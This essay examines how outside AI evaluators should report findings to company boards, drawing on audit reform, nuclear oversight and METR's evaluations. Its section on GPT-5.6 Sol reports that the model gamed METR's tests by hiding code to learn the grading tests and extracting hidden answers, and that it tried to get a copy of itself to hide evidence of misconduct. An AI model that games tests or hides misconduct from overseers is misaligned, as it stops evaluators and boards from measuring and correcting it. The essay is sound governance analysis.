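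Evaluators make mistakes, and the company's own staff are usually the only people who can catch them. The Hugging Face investigators had to return to OpenAI twice because the data behind their earlier reports were in doubt or incomplete. A board that had received the first version would have begun its discussions with an unreliable account and had to correct parts of it later. Evaluation methods also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. Such results could easily mislead a director about a system that works for hours with tools.

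A correct finding can still give the wrong impression. For example, the unwatched tenth of agent activity might consist of agents running in a sealed test environment with no network connection. The evaluator would be right to report the gap, but the head of monitoring would also be right that it hardly matters. If the directors hear only from the evaluator, they may order an expensive fix for a harmless gap.

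The engineers making that repair would have to stop doing something else. An evaluator who spends three weeks in a company learns about the handful of weaknesses they find, while the security team may have a list of two hundred, some of them worse. Management is responsible for ranking them, and it can't do that if the board keeps moving items to the top because an outsider happened to find them.

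Management also has to carry out the fix, and can often do so before a board could meet. Anthropic took less than a day to repair one of the faults METR found, and preparing a board paper first would have helped nobody.

Pate's own letter contains an unexpected argument on management's side. In the document he sent straight to a directors' committee, he criticised the utility for setting up too many checks outside the normal chain of command. One of them was a plan to hire outside technical experts who would review management's programmes and advise the board's nuclear committee. He accepted that some of the measures were appropriate or even necessary. But he thought that together they were excessive, that staff would take them as a sign that top management had no faith in the new managers, and that they would weaken accountability. If an outsider is always checking, a manager may come to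 feel that finding the problem is the outsider's job. Pate also believed that the operators' resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made their behaviour worse. (They were also the people who finally exposed it, so he had a more complicated example than he perhaps wanted.)

Evaluators also rely on what staff tell them. An engineer demonstrating a monitoring system might mention that one component fails every few days and that the team restarts it by hand. The evaluator may learn more from that remark than from a week of testing. But if the engineer expects the remark to appear in a report to the directors, and the chief executive to ask who made it, the engineer will probably say that the component is performing within expectations. Staff might then ask for a lawyer or manager to sit in on interviews, and the evaluator would be left with what it could discover unaided.

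Some employees may be less open with an evaluator who reports to the board, but others hold back when they expect their remarks to go to management. Which group is larger probably varies between teams. An evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting how the system works without naming who explained it, although in a team of four, readers may still be able to guess.

Errors, context and ranking are reasons for management to comment on a finding, and speed is a reason to tell management immediately. None of these reasons requires directors to wait until management has finished. The points about authority and openness are harder to answer, because they concern how people behave once they know that evaluators report directly to the board.

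### What a chief executive tells a watchful board

A chief executive may also respond to closer oversight by telling the board less. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) built an economic model around directors' two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring him. He knows things about the company that they do not, and must decide whether to share them.

A CEO who shares information with the board gets better advice. But a well-informed board also monitors him more intensively, and an independent board is a tougher monitor than a friendly one. He may therefore withhold information from an independent board. Suppose, for illustration, that good advice on a plan is worth 10 to him and being overruled by the board is a loss of 20. Sharing what he knows makes a friendly board 30 percentage points more likely to overrule him, and an independent board 70 points more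 likely. The expected loss from sharing is then 6 with the friendly board and 14 with the independent one. Since the advice is worth 10, he shares the information only with the friendly board.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that a management-friendly board can be the best choice. A tough board that knows little may do worse for the company than a gentler one that knows a lot. In an earlier version of their paper, the manager worries that the board will use his information to revise its opinion of his ability, and Adams and Ferreira show that directors might commit in advance to monitoring less.

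Direct reporting changes one premise of this argument. In the model, directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what he knows. An evaluator would give them a second source, so they would learn about the monitoring gap even if he kept quiet about it. The deterrent effect also matters less for this sort of finding than for something such as a plan to enter a new market. Directors have little useful advice on how to monitor thousands of agents, so he already had little to gain from telling them. On Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, a chief executive is least likely to volunteer the information that an evaluator would bring.

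If evaluators report directly to the board, a chief executive who has had two unpleasant meetings over their reports may stop thinking aloud in front of the directors about unreleased models or relations with the government. The directors won't learn about those subjects from an evaluator. Besides choosing when to invite an evaluator, he can pick a less contentious subject or keep the evaluator away from the part of the system that worries him, in which case the board would get accurate reports about less important matters.

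A related model supports the idea that relations would cool. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that boards should be friendly when the chief executive starts with a large information advantage, and less friendly as information becomes easier for them to acquire. A board that received an evaluator's report directly would get information with very little effort. Some people would consider a less friendly board at a frontier AI company an improvement, and in Toner's account the lack of reliable information did more harm than any excessive friendliness.

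These are models, and neither concerns AI or outside evaluators. They show how direct reporting could plausibly leave a board knowing less about some things, but they cannot show how large the effect would be.

### Sending the report to both

Under the joint route, the board and management receive the report on the same day, which addresses much of management's case. Engineers can start on the repair immediately. Management can attach comments explaining that the unwatched agents have no network access or that five other problems are more urgent, and the directors can read both documents together.

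There should be a little time to correct factual mistakes before a report goes to the board, and the correction period that Charnock and colleagues propose for public reports could work for private ones too. The period should have a fixed length, perhaps five working days, and the directors should receive the report when it ends, whether or not the evaluator and management agree. INPO in effect told management first and escalated later, but it had no deadline for automatic escalation and went on telling management for more than two years.

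Under the joint route, the finding can reach the board through management or directly from the evaluator. Using the opening arithmetic, if management's chain delivers it intact 51% of the time and the evaluator's own copy does so 90% of the time, at least one succeeds about 95% of the time, provided the two don't fail for the same reason. But both could fail because the evaluator softened its wording to stay on good terms with the company, or because the directors don't understand either version. Financial auditors' experience may offer some evidence about the first problem.

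If every minor fault goes to the board on the day the evaluator writes it down, directors will have more reports than they have time for. The evaluator could grade each finding by severity, send the trivial ones to the responsible team and reserve joint delivery for the serious ones. As with escalation, the evaluator would have to decide the grades itself, though it could hear management's view first.

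Joint delivery does little to stop staff from keeping quiet or a chief executive from narrowing the scope of the next evaluation. The board could address the second problem by agreeing the scope directly with the evaluator and asking for a list of any access the company refused. Directors would then at least know which parts of the company the evaluator had not examined.

The board should also let the evaluator read management's reply. INPO gave the two senior executives a copy of what it had told the directors' committee in August 1987, and the chief operating officer brought his rebuttal to Pate within two weeks. The rebuttal included the claim about the consultancy's conclusions, which the consultancy's president contradicted a day later. If the chief operating officer had made that claim only to the directors, they would have had to weigh INPO's opinion against what sounded like an independent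 expert's, without knowing that the expert agreed with INPO.

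## Did answering to the board make auditors more independent?

An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a finding before management sees it. Sending the report to the board doesn't prevent this if management still chooses the evaluator. Financial auditors faced the same temptation for decades, and in 2002 US law tried to address it by making them answer to directors. Research since then suggests that directors became much better monitors, but managers kept much of their influence over which auditors were hired.

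### When management was the client

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of people outside management, mainly the shareholders, but the company pays for the audit. Before 2002, executives usually negotiated the fee and chose the auditor who would check their figures. *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), published by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that an auditor who sees management as an employer with power over hiring, firing and pay may lack the incentive to raise concerns.

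Professional standards reflected the same relationship. Until 2012, auditors had to agree with management on the terms of their work, according to FM magazine's *New US auditing standard deems effective communication “integral”*.

Auditors had some contact with directors long before directors had much say over them. The SEC had encouraged companies to form audit committees since the early 1940s, and stock exchanges first adopted requirements for them in the 1970s. But the trade magazine CFO reports that auditors surveyed by three accounting professors in 2000 often described passive committees that went through the motions and met with the auditor two or three times a year.

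The audit firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it was checking. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 301 of the act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), makes a company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting. The auditor must "report directly" to the committee. The committee's members must be directors who take no consulting or advisory fees from the company and have no other affiliation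 with it. The committee decides how much the company must pay the auditor and any lawyers or other advisers the committee hires. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that doesn't comply. Under the SEC's version of the rule, the committee also has the final say on the auditor's fees and can dismiss the auditor.

The rule covers accounting firms that audit listed companies. Google and Meta must follow it for their financial auditors, but it doesn't apply to the people who test their models.

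Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the committee about any alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management, explain their consequences and say which it prefers. For example, a company might want to count all the revenue from a three-year contract now, while the auditor would rather spread it over the three years, and the accounting rules might allow either. The auditor must also give the committee its other important written exchanges with management, such as a list of errors that management hasn't corrected. The directors therefore receive these documents even if an executive presents the accounts in the best light.

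Section 303 of the act also makes it unlawful for an officer or director to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a non-profit body that sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Its *AS 1301* (2012) requires the auditor to tell the committee about any disagreement with management that could be significant to the accounts or the auditor's report, even if the two have since settled it. It exempts differences that arose from incomplete facts and disappeared once the auditor had the rest. This is a sensible way to separate real disputes from misunderstandings, and a contract with an AI evaluator could copy it almost word for word.

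The auditor must also report any serious difficulty in doing the work, such as managers who delay or withhold information, unavailable staff, unreasonable restrictions, or too little time. It must point out possible bias in management's estimates even when each one is reasonable by itself. For example, if all ten of a company's estimates fall at the flattering end of their ranges, the auditor should tell the committee. The auditor must also disclose important matters it discussed with management while getting the job, which makes it risky to win a client by promising leniency on a difficult accounting question.

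If an auditor has a concern about a significant matter and knows that management has consulted other accountants about it, the auditor must give the audit committee its own view. A similar rule would have been useful at Peach Bottom, where an executive misreported an outside consultancy's conclusions.

All of this must happen before the auditor issues its report. Management may explain some of the accounting matters to the committee, but only if the auditor joins the discussion, confirms that management has covered them adequately and adds anything management left out. This arrangement is very close to the joint route for AI findings.

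The PCAOB can require auditors to communicate with audit committees, but it can't require directors to consider what they're told because, as FM magazine notes, it has no authority over the committees. *Audit Focus*, a PCAOB guidance note for auditors, also reports that PCAOB staff continue to find many deficiencies in how auditors communicate with committees.

### Better committees, but managers still choose

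In 2006 the same three professors went back to auditors to ask what had changed. *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010) draws on interviews with 30 managers and partners from three of the four largest accounting firms. CFO's account of the interviews describes a large change in the audit committees, which now met the auditor more than six times a year on average. The auditors found them more knowledgeable, more powerful and much more willing to ask hard questions.

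But the auditors still described management as "the driving force" in hiring and firing audit firms. Some thought chief executives had become more involved since the law passed, because they had realised how much an audit firm could affect the business. Wright said that committees defer to managers because directors tend to trust the judgement of people who work with the auditors every day.

About half of the auditors said talking to the committee didn't help resolve disagreements with management. The two sides often reached a settlement first and then presented it to the committee. Wright saw some merit in this, since a committee can't deal with every problem, but he worried that important matters could get lost.

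These are the recollections of 30 people from one side of the relationship, interviewed six years before *AS 1301* and its rule on settled disagreements. Directors gave a similar account, however. *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, by Cohen, Hayes and colleagues, reports interviews with 22 experienced directors of US companies. They said that the act had improved the committee's monitoring, and gave much of the credit to its requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. The paper also found that committees differed in how far they got involved in accounting disputes, because they read the law differently.

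*How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) follows one company as it chose its auditor. The company had invited bids when the partner in charge of its audit was due to rotate off, and recent legislation gave the decision to the board's audit committee. But the bidders focused on the managers, and tried to stand out by repeatedly showing how responsive and committed to them they would be. The committee then delegated the decision to management, and the company changed firms.

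One company's experience doesn't establish how common this is, but it shows that bidders can work out who really makes the decision, even when the law assigns it to someone else. If a frontier AI company's board hires an evaluator on the head of safety's recommendation, the evaluator will probably learn to please the head of safety.

The yearly review of an existing auditor can have the same weakness. Fiolleau, Pomeroy and McCracken (2022) argue that the usual review mostly measures whether the lead partner can align their views with management's. Some committees now fill in questionnaires that also cover the rest of the audit team, and surprising answers can lead to changes in who works on the audit.

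When committees choose auditors themselves, they seem to want the right things. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked committee members to choose repeatedly between hypothetical auditors with different strengths and weaknesses. Members cared most about accuracy, followed closely by the quality of communication. Both mattered more than experience, quality controls or the firm's record with inspectors, and interviews with committee members supported the result. However, hypothetical choices leave out any pressure from a finance chief who prefers another firm.

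It is less clear whether companies reported their accounts more honestly. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* (2016) compares companies that the reforms forced to change with companies that already complied. Fraud fell significantly where companies had to make the whole board more independent. Requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect, and banning most of the other services auditors sold to their clients did not reduce fraud.

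For AI companies, the result on whole boards suggests that a well-designed safety committee may not make up for a board that generally does what the chief executive wants. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of direct reporting, because all listed companies had to give their audit committees power over the auditor, including companies whose directors were already independent. The comparison would therefore miss any benefit that both groups received equally.

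Whatever improvement followed the act could also be explained by the new inspections of auditors. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes how PCAOB inspectors publish problems with individual audits, naming the audit firm but not its client. They also review each firm as a whole, including whether its culture puts profit ahead of good work, and give it a year to fix any deficiencies. Auditors who knew that an inspector might review their work had a reason to be careful even if the client's audit committee was not paying attention.

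*Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) contradicts the reasoning behind section 301. In the study, auditors and the people who prepare a company's accounts saw management as more powerful when it controlled hiring. But auditors who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it, perhaps because they felt a greater need to push back. One surprising correlation doesn't justify returning hiring to management, but it is a reason not to assume that auditors always give way to whoever hires them.

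### When the board is the more threatening reader

Reporting to directors can make auditors more reluctant to report a high risk of fraud. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) had 172 experienced internal auditors assess fraud risk and report to either the audit committee or management. The auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk to the committee, so they gave it lower assessments than they would have given management.

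Internal auditors are employees, so the result may not fully apply to external evaluators. An internal auditor who tells directors that managers may be committing fraud is making a serious accusation against people they have to keep working with. If the auditor raises the concern with management first, it can start as a question. An external evaluator has no job at the company to lose, but may need the same managers' help to regain access, a worry that the Hugging Face investigators shared.

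Much may depend on whether the evaluator can choose when to go to the board. If it can, going to the board looks hostile, and a nervous evaluator will find reasons to wait. If its contract requires it to send every serious finding to the directors, it can truthfully tell an angry executive that it had no choice. Financial auditors have this protection under section 204 and *AS 1301*. The internal auditors in the experiment couldn't choose where their assessments went and lowered them anyway, so a duty to report doesn't remove the temptation to grade a problem as less serious than it is. A contract that defined "serious" in advance would leave less room to understate a problem.

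### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from a two-year field experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high potential to pollute to commission an annual environmental audit. The audit team visited in three different seasons, took measurements, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

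A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports proved inaccurate. But each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors had apparently skipped them to save money.

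All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment, and 3ie, which helped to fund it, gives the number under the new system as 233. The researchers made four changes for those plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent an independent agency, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
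- In the second year they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because much lower ones would have attracted attention. Under the new system, the share of false reports was 23 percentage points (80%) lower, at about 6%. Duflo and colleagues also found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

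The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The new system did not change who received the reports. Under the old system, they already went to a regulator outside the company that could fine or close a plant, yet nearly a third of the audits were false. The regulator trusted the audits so little that its review was mostly a formality.

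### Who receives, who appoints and who pays

| Arrangement | Who receives the report | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant and the regulator | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | No change | Random assignment | A central pool, at a flat rate |
| Listed US companies since Sarbanes-Oxley | The audit committee | The committee, often on management's advice | The company, at a fee the committee approves |
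| The Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, and the public in a shorter version | OpenAI | No fee, but free model access |

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that changing who receives a report isn't enough when the audited company controls the auditor's income. It can't show whether appointment or payment matters more, because both changed at the same time, and independent checks were added too. Sarbanes-Oxley has the same problem on a larger scale, because Congress changed whom auditors report to, who appoints them and who supervises them in one act.

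Moving the power to appoint auditors from management to a board committee may achieve less than reformers hope. In an invented example, keeping a client is worth 100 to an auditor, and reporting an unwelcome problem cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50% if management decides. The auditor's expected loss from reporting is then 40. If the decision moves to a committee that follows management's advice three times out of four and otherwise ignores the dispute, the expected loss is still 30. It falls to 10 if the committee follows that advice only one time in four. On this reasoning, the effect of the reform depends on how willing the committee is to use its power.

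Receiving the report directly still matters because it gives directors information that management might have filtered out, provided the auditor has reported it honestly. Appointment, pay and outside checks affect whether the auditor does so. A board that arranges only to receive AI evaluators' reports directly keeps management from filtering honest findings, but does not make the less honest evaluators more candid.

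Paying auditors from a central pool, as in Gujarat, goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley did. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a company reviewing itself, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the company pays, as in most outside audits of algorithms. The top grade is an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights. An evaluator that a board hires with company money doesn't reach the top grade, however independent the directors are.

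### The AI evaluator's weaker position

A listed company can replace its auditor but must have one, while a frontier AI company can generally replace its outside evaluators or use none. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no law yet requires outside evaluations, though some companies have signed the EU code that calls for them. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies. These evaluators can't set their own terms, as scarce experts often can, because a company that dislikes the terms can release its model without an outside evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

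SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five business days of pre-release testing on OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its work to fit, but then got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, gives 20 business days as the minimum an independent evaluation often needs. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before public release.

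*AS 1301* requires financial auditors to tell the audit committee if they were given an unreasonably short time, so an auditor in SecureBio's position would have had to report it. An AI company's board could adopt the same rule now. The evaluator would state how much time it requested, how much it got and what it left out. Directors wouldn't need to understand biology to notice the gap between four days and twenty, and management would have to explain it.

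Other parts of the accounting model depend on standards that AI evaluation doesn't have yet. An accountant who disagrees with management can point to an accounting rule, but an evaluator who thinks a monitoring system is too weak usually has only their own judgement, and the chief executive can answer that another evaluator would have passed it. A board committee asked to settle the dispute would often have no standard to apply. NPR found no standards for how evaluators should work with companies or for what their reports must include. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

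METR charges the companies no fee, but it depends on them for access and has personal ties to them. NPR reports that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of the companies. METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs potential bias against the skills it needs. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties might leave few people who could do the work.

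METR has no fee for a board to take over. The equivalent for such an evaluator is access, and the earlier calculation also works if the 100 stands for next year's access instead of next year's contract. A board that wanted to copy section 301 would therefore have to control the evaluator's access. It could sign the agreement itself, fix the access for, say, two years, and require its own consent before anyone shortened or narrowed it. Management could then not end the relationship over one bad report. It could still recommend against renewal after the two years, and the experience of audit committees suggests that directors would often listen, though they could at least ask the evaluator for its side first.

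Commercial evaluators raise a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply its embedded evaluators. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict. It resembles Arthur Andersen's position at Enron, but the finding that banning auditors' other services did not reduce fraud is a reason not to assume that the relationship will compromise Accenture's evaluations. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work and to document how they manage any conflict. If Anthropic's directors appointed the evaluators, that disclosure should go to them.

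Koivula and Tlaie propose to stop companies from choosing or directly paying their assessors. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. A company investing between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is similar to large US companies' audit fees. They would also rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

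This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, and it would probably do more for evaluators' independence than changing whom they report to. It couldn't copy the experiment exactly, because the Gujarat plants required broadly similar auditing skills, while random assignment of AI evaluators could send biologists to inspect the monitoring of coding agents. The fund would have to match evaluators to the work, which would give companies a reason to lobby whoever did the matching.

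A fund also can't force companies to admit its assessors. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, while an AI company that turned away the fund's assessor would, for now, risk some bad publicity. Kokotajlo argues that the law should require evaluations and set how extensive they must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It also calls for boards as well as executives to receive full, unredacted reports.

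Until some of that exists, a board could copy the part of the Gujarat experiment that needs no fund or law by paying a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, without telling the first which ones. This would work reasonably well for capability tests, because the second team can run the same tasks on the same model. It would work less well for an embedded assessment, because the systems change from week to week and staff will answer a question differently the second time.

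## Can directors understand the findings?

An evaluator can give directors a finding that management hasn't edited and still fail to inform them. Suppose it tells the board that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the head of safety replies that the evaluator ran the test badly. Directors who can't judge the test will usually trust the executive, whom they see at every meeting and who knows the system far better, much as audit committees follow managers' advice on which auditor to hire. Management then shapes what the board believes, just as it did before direct reporting. The new arrangement may even do harm, because everyone can now say that the board heard independent evidence.

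The objection is weaker for some findings than for others. Directors without technical training can understand that a tenth of the agents' activity goes unmonitored. Measurements of what a model can do are often much harder to interpret, as with METR's attempt to measure one OpenAI model.

### Three numbers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with three estimates of the model's "time horizon": 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

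A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long those tasks take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It will probably finish much faster than the person, so the horizon does not measure how long the model can work on its own.

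GPT-5.6 Sol complicated the scoring by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

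METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave the estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how scoring can change the answer so much. Suppose that, when cheating counts as failure, a model succeeds at 65% of four-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate falls 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, so it reaches 50% at about 11 hours. Now suppose that counting cheating as success raises those rates to 74% and 66%. The success rate then falls only four points per doubling and reaches 50% at 256 hours.

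METR's real curve depends just as heavily on a few long tasks, though it isn't a straight line. The test version METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. None takes longer than 30 hours, as METR (2026) noted in March, so an estimate of 270 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond the longest task. METR had already warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

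### What a director would need to ask

A director would naturally ask which number is right, but that question has no good answer. The lowest figure estimates what the model can do within the rules. The highest also counts successes it achieved by breaking them, which are weak evidence that it can write the software but may matter a lot to someone worried about hacking.

A more useful question would be what METR concluded and why. METR believed that the model was not significantly ahead of others at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's reassurance therefore relied partly on information from management, and a director should ask whether anyone outside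 the company had checked those scores.

The director should also ask about the cheating itself. METR saw or heard of other bad behaviour, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because this suggested that it would notice worse ones too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

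A chart may show incidents falling because the models have improved or because monitoring has stopped catching the incidents. A director would probably take the chart as good news, but would need to know the cause to interpret it. METR says that an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine the cause, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

A one-line summary can easily hide all of this. Management could tell the board that METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours. That is the result of METR's standard method, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that it would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Directors would conclude that little had changed. An alarmed employee could instead use the high estimate and write that the model can do nearly seven weeks of human work. Neutral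 readers also emphasised different things. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) led with the scoring, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating.

An honest summary needs only slightly more space. It could tell directors that METR could not measure the model reliably because the model cheated so often, but that other evidence, some of it from OpenAI, suggested it was not far ahead of existing models. A director could understand that and ask sensible questions without knowing how METR fits its curve. A careful evaluator can explain more than the objection implies, although the objection is right that a director who received only the number could not interpret it.

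### What evaluators say about their own methods

Time horizons are imprecise even when models don't cheat. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the measure's main authors said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The note adds that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. It also warns against assuming that a model with a four-hour horizon can automate four-hour jobs, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

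Other evaluators are just as cautious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results are very informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Even so, Conrad Stosz of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

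Technical training would not remove this uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and its evaluators had unusually deep access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. That concern is no reason to withhold the evidence from Anthropic's directors, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A director with a doctorate in machine learning who read every page might still have been unsure.

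When experts can't settle a question, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime. This is a normal job for a board, and directors don't need to be engineers to do it. But they need a standard, and few companies have given them one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published safety policies, and all got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many of the policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A board could insist on clearer definitions before the next finding.

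### Who sits on the safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has considerable technical expertise. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and oversees safety at both. Its chair, Zico Kolter, headed Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined the board in 2024. OpenAI said then that his research included automated ways to evaluate how robust AI models are. He could probably have explained the GPT-5.6 Sol result to his colleagues without outside help.

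Paul Christiano joined him in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government, but in that role he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He also attends the operating company's board meetings but has no vote.

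When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive whose safety decisions the committee would review. heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reports that by that September Kolter was in charge and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. D'Angelo had been an early chief technology officer at Facebook, Nakasone was a retired general with a background in cybersecurity, and Seligman was a lawyer.

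Anthropic, by contrast, has chosen directors from outside AI research for its board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that in October 2026 the committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan is probably used to making decisions from trial results with wide margins of error, which would help with a figure like METR's. But if the two disagreed with Anthropic's engineers about whether a test was valid, they would need someone else to explain the dispute.

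Anthropic's directors might turn for help to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, comments that the trust still looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Even if the trustees understand a finding, the directors may still not.

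Anthropic's founders have plenty of technical knowledge, but they largely run the company. Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, so an evaluator who wrote to the chair would be writing to management, as at Peach Bottom. The safety and risk committee is a better recipient, even if its members need more help understanding the findings.

Directors can also get help from people inside the company who are independent of the team under review, if there are any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores are based on the companies' written policies, so some may have had staff in these roles without mentioning them.

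### One expert on the committee

US law offers a model for adding expertise to a board. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company to disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, to explain why. When a committee has such an expert, the other members can rely on at least one colleague who knows how companies prepare accounts and where they might hide a loss.

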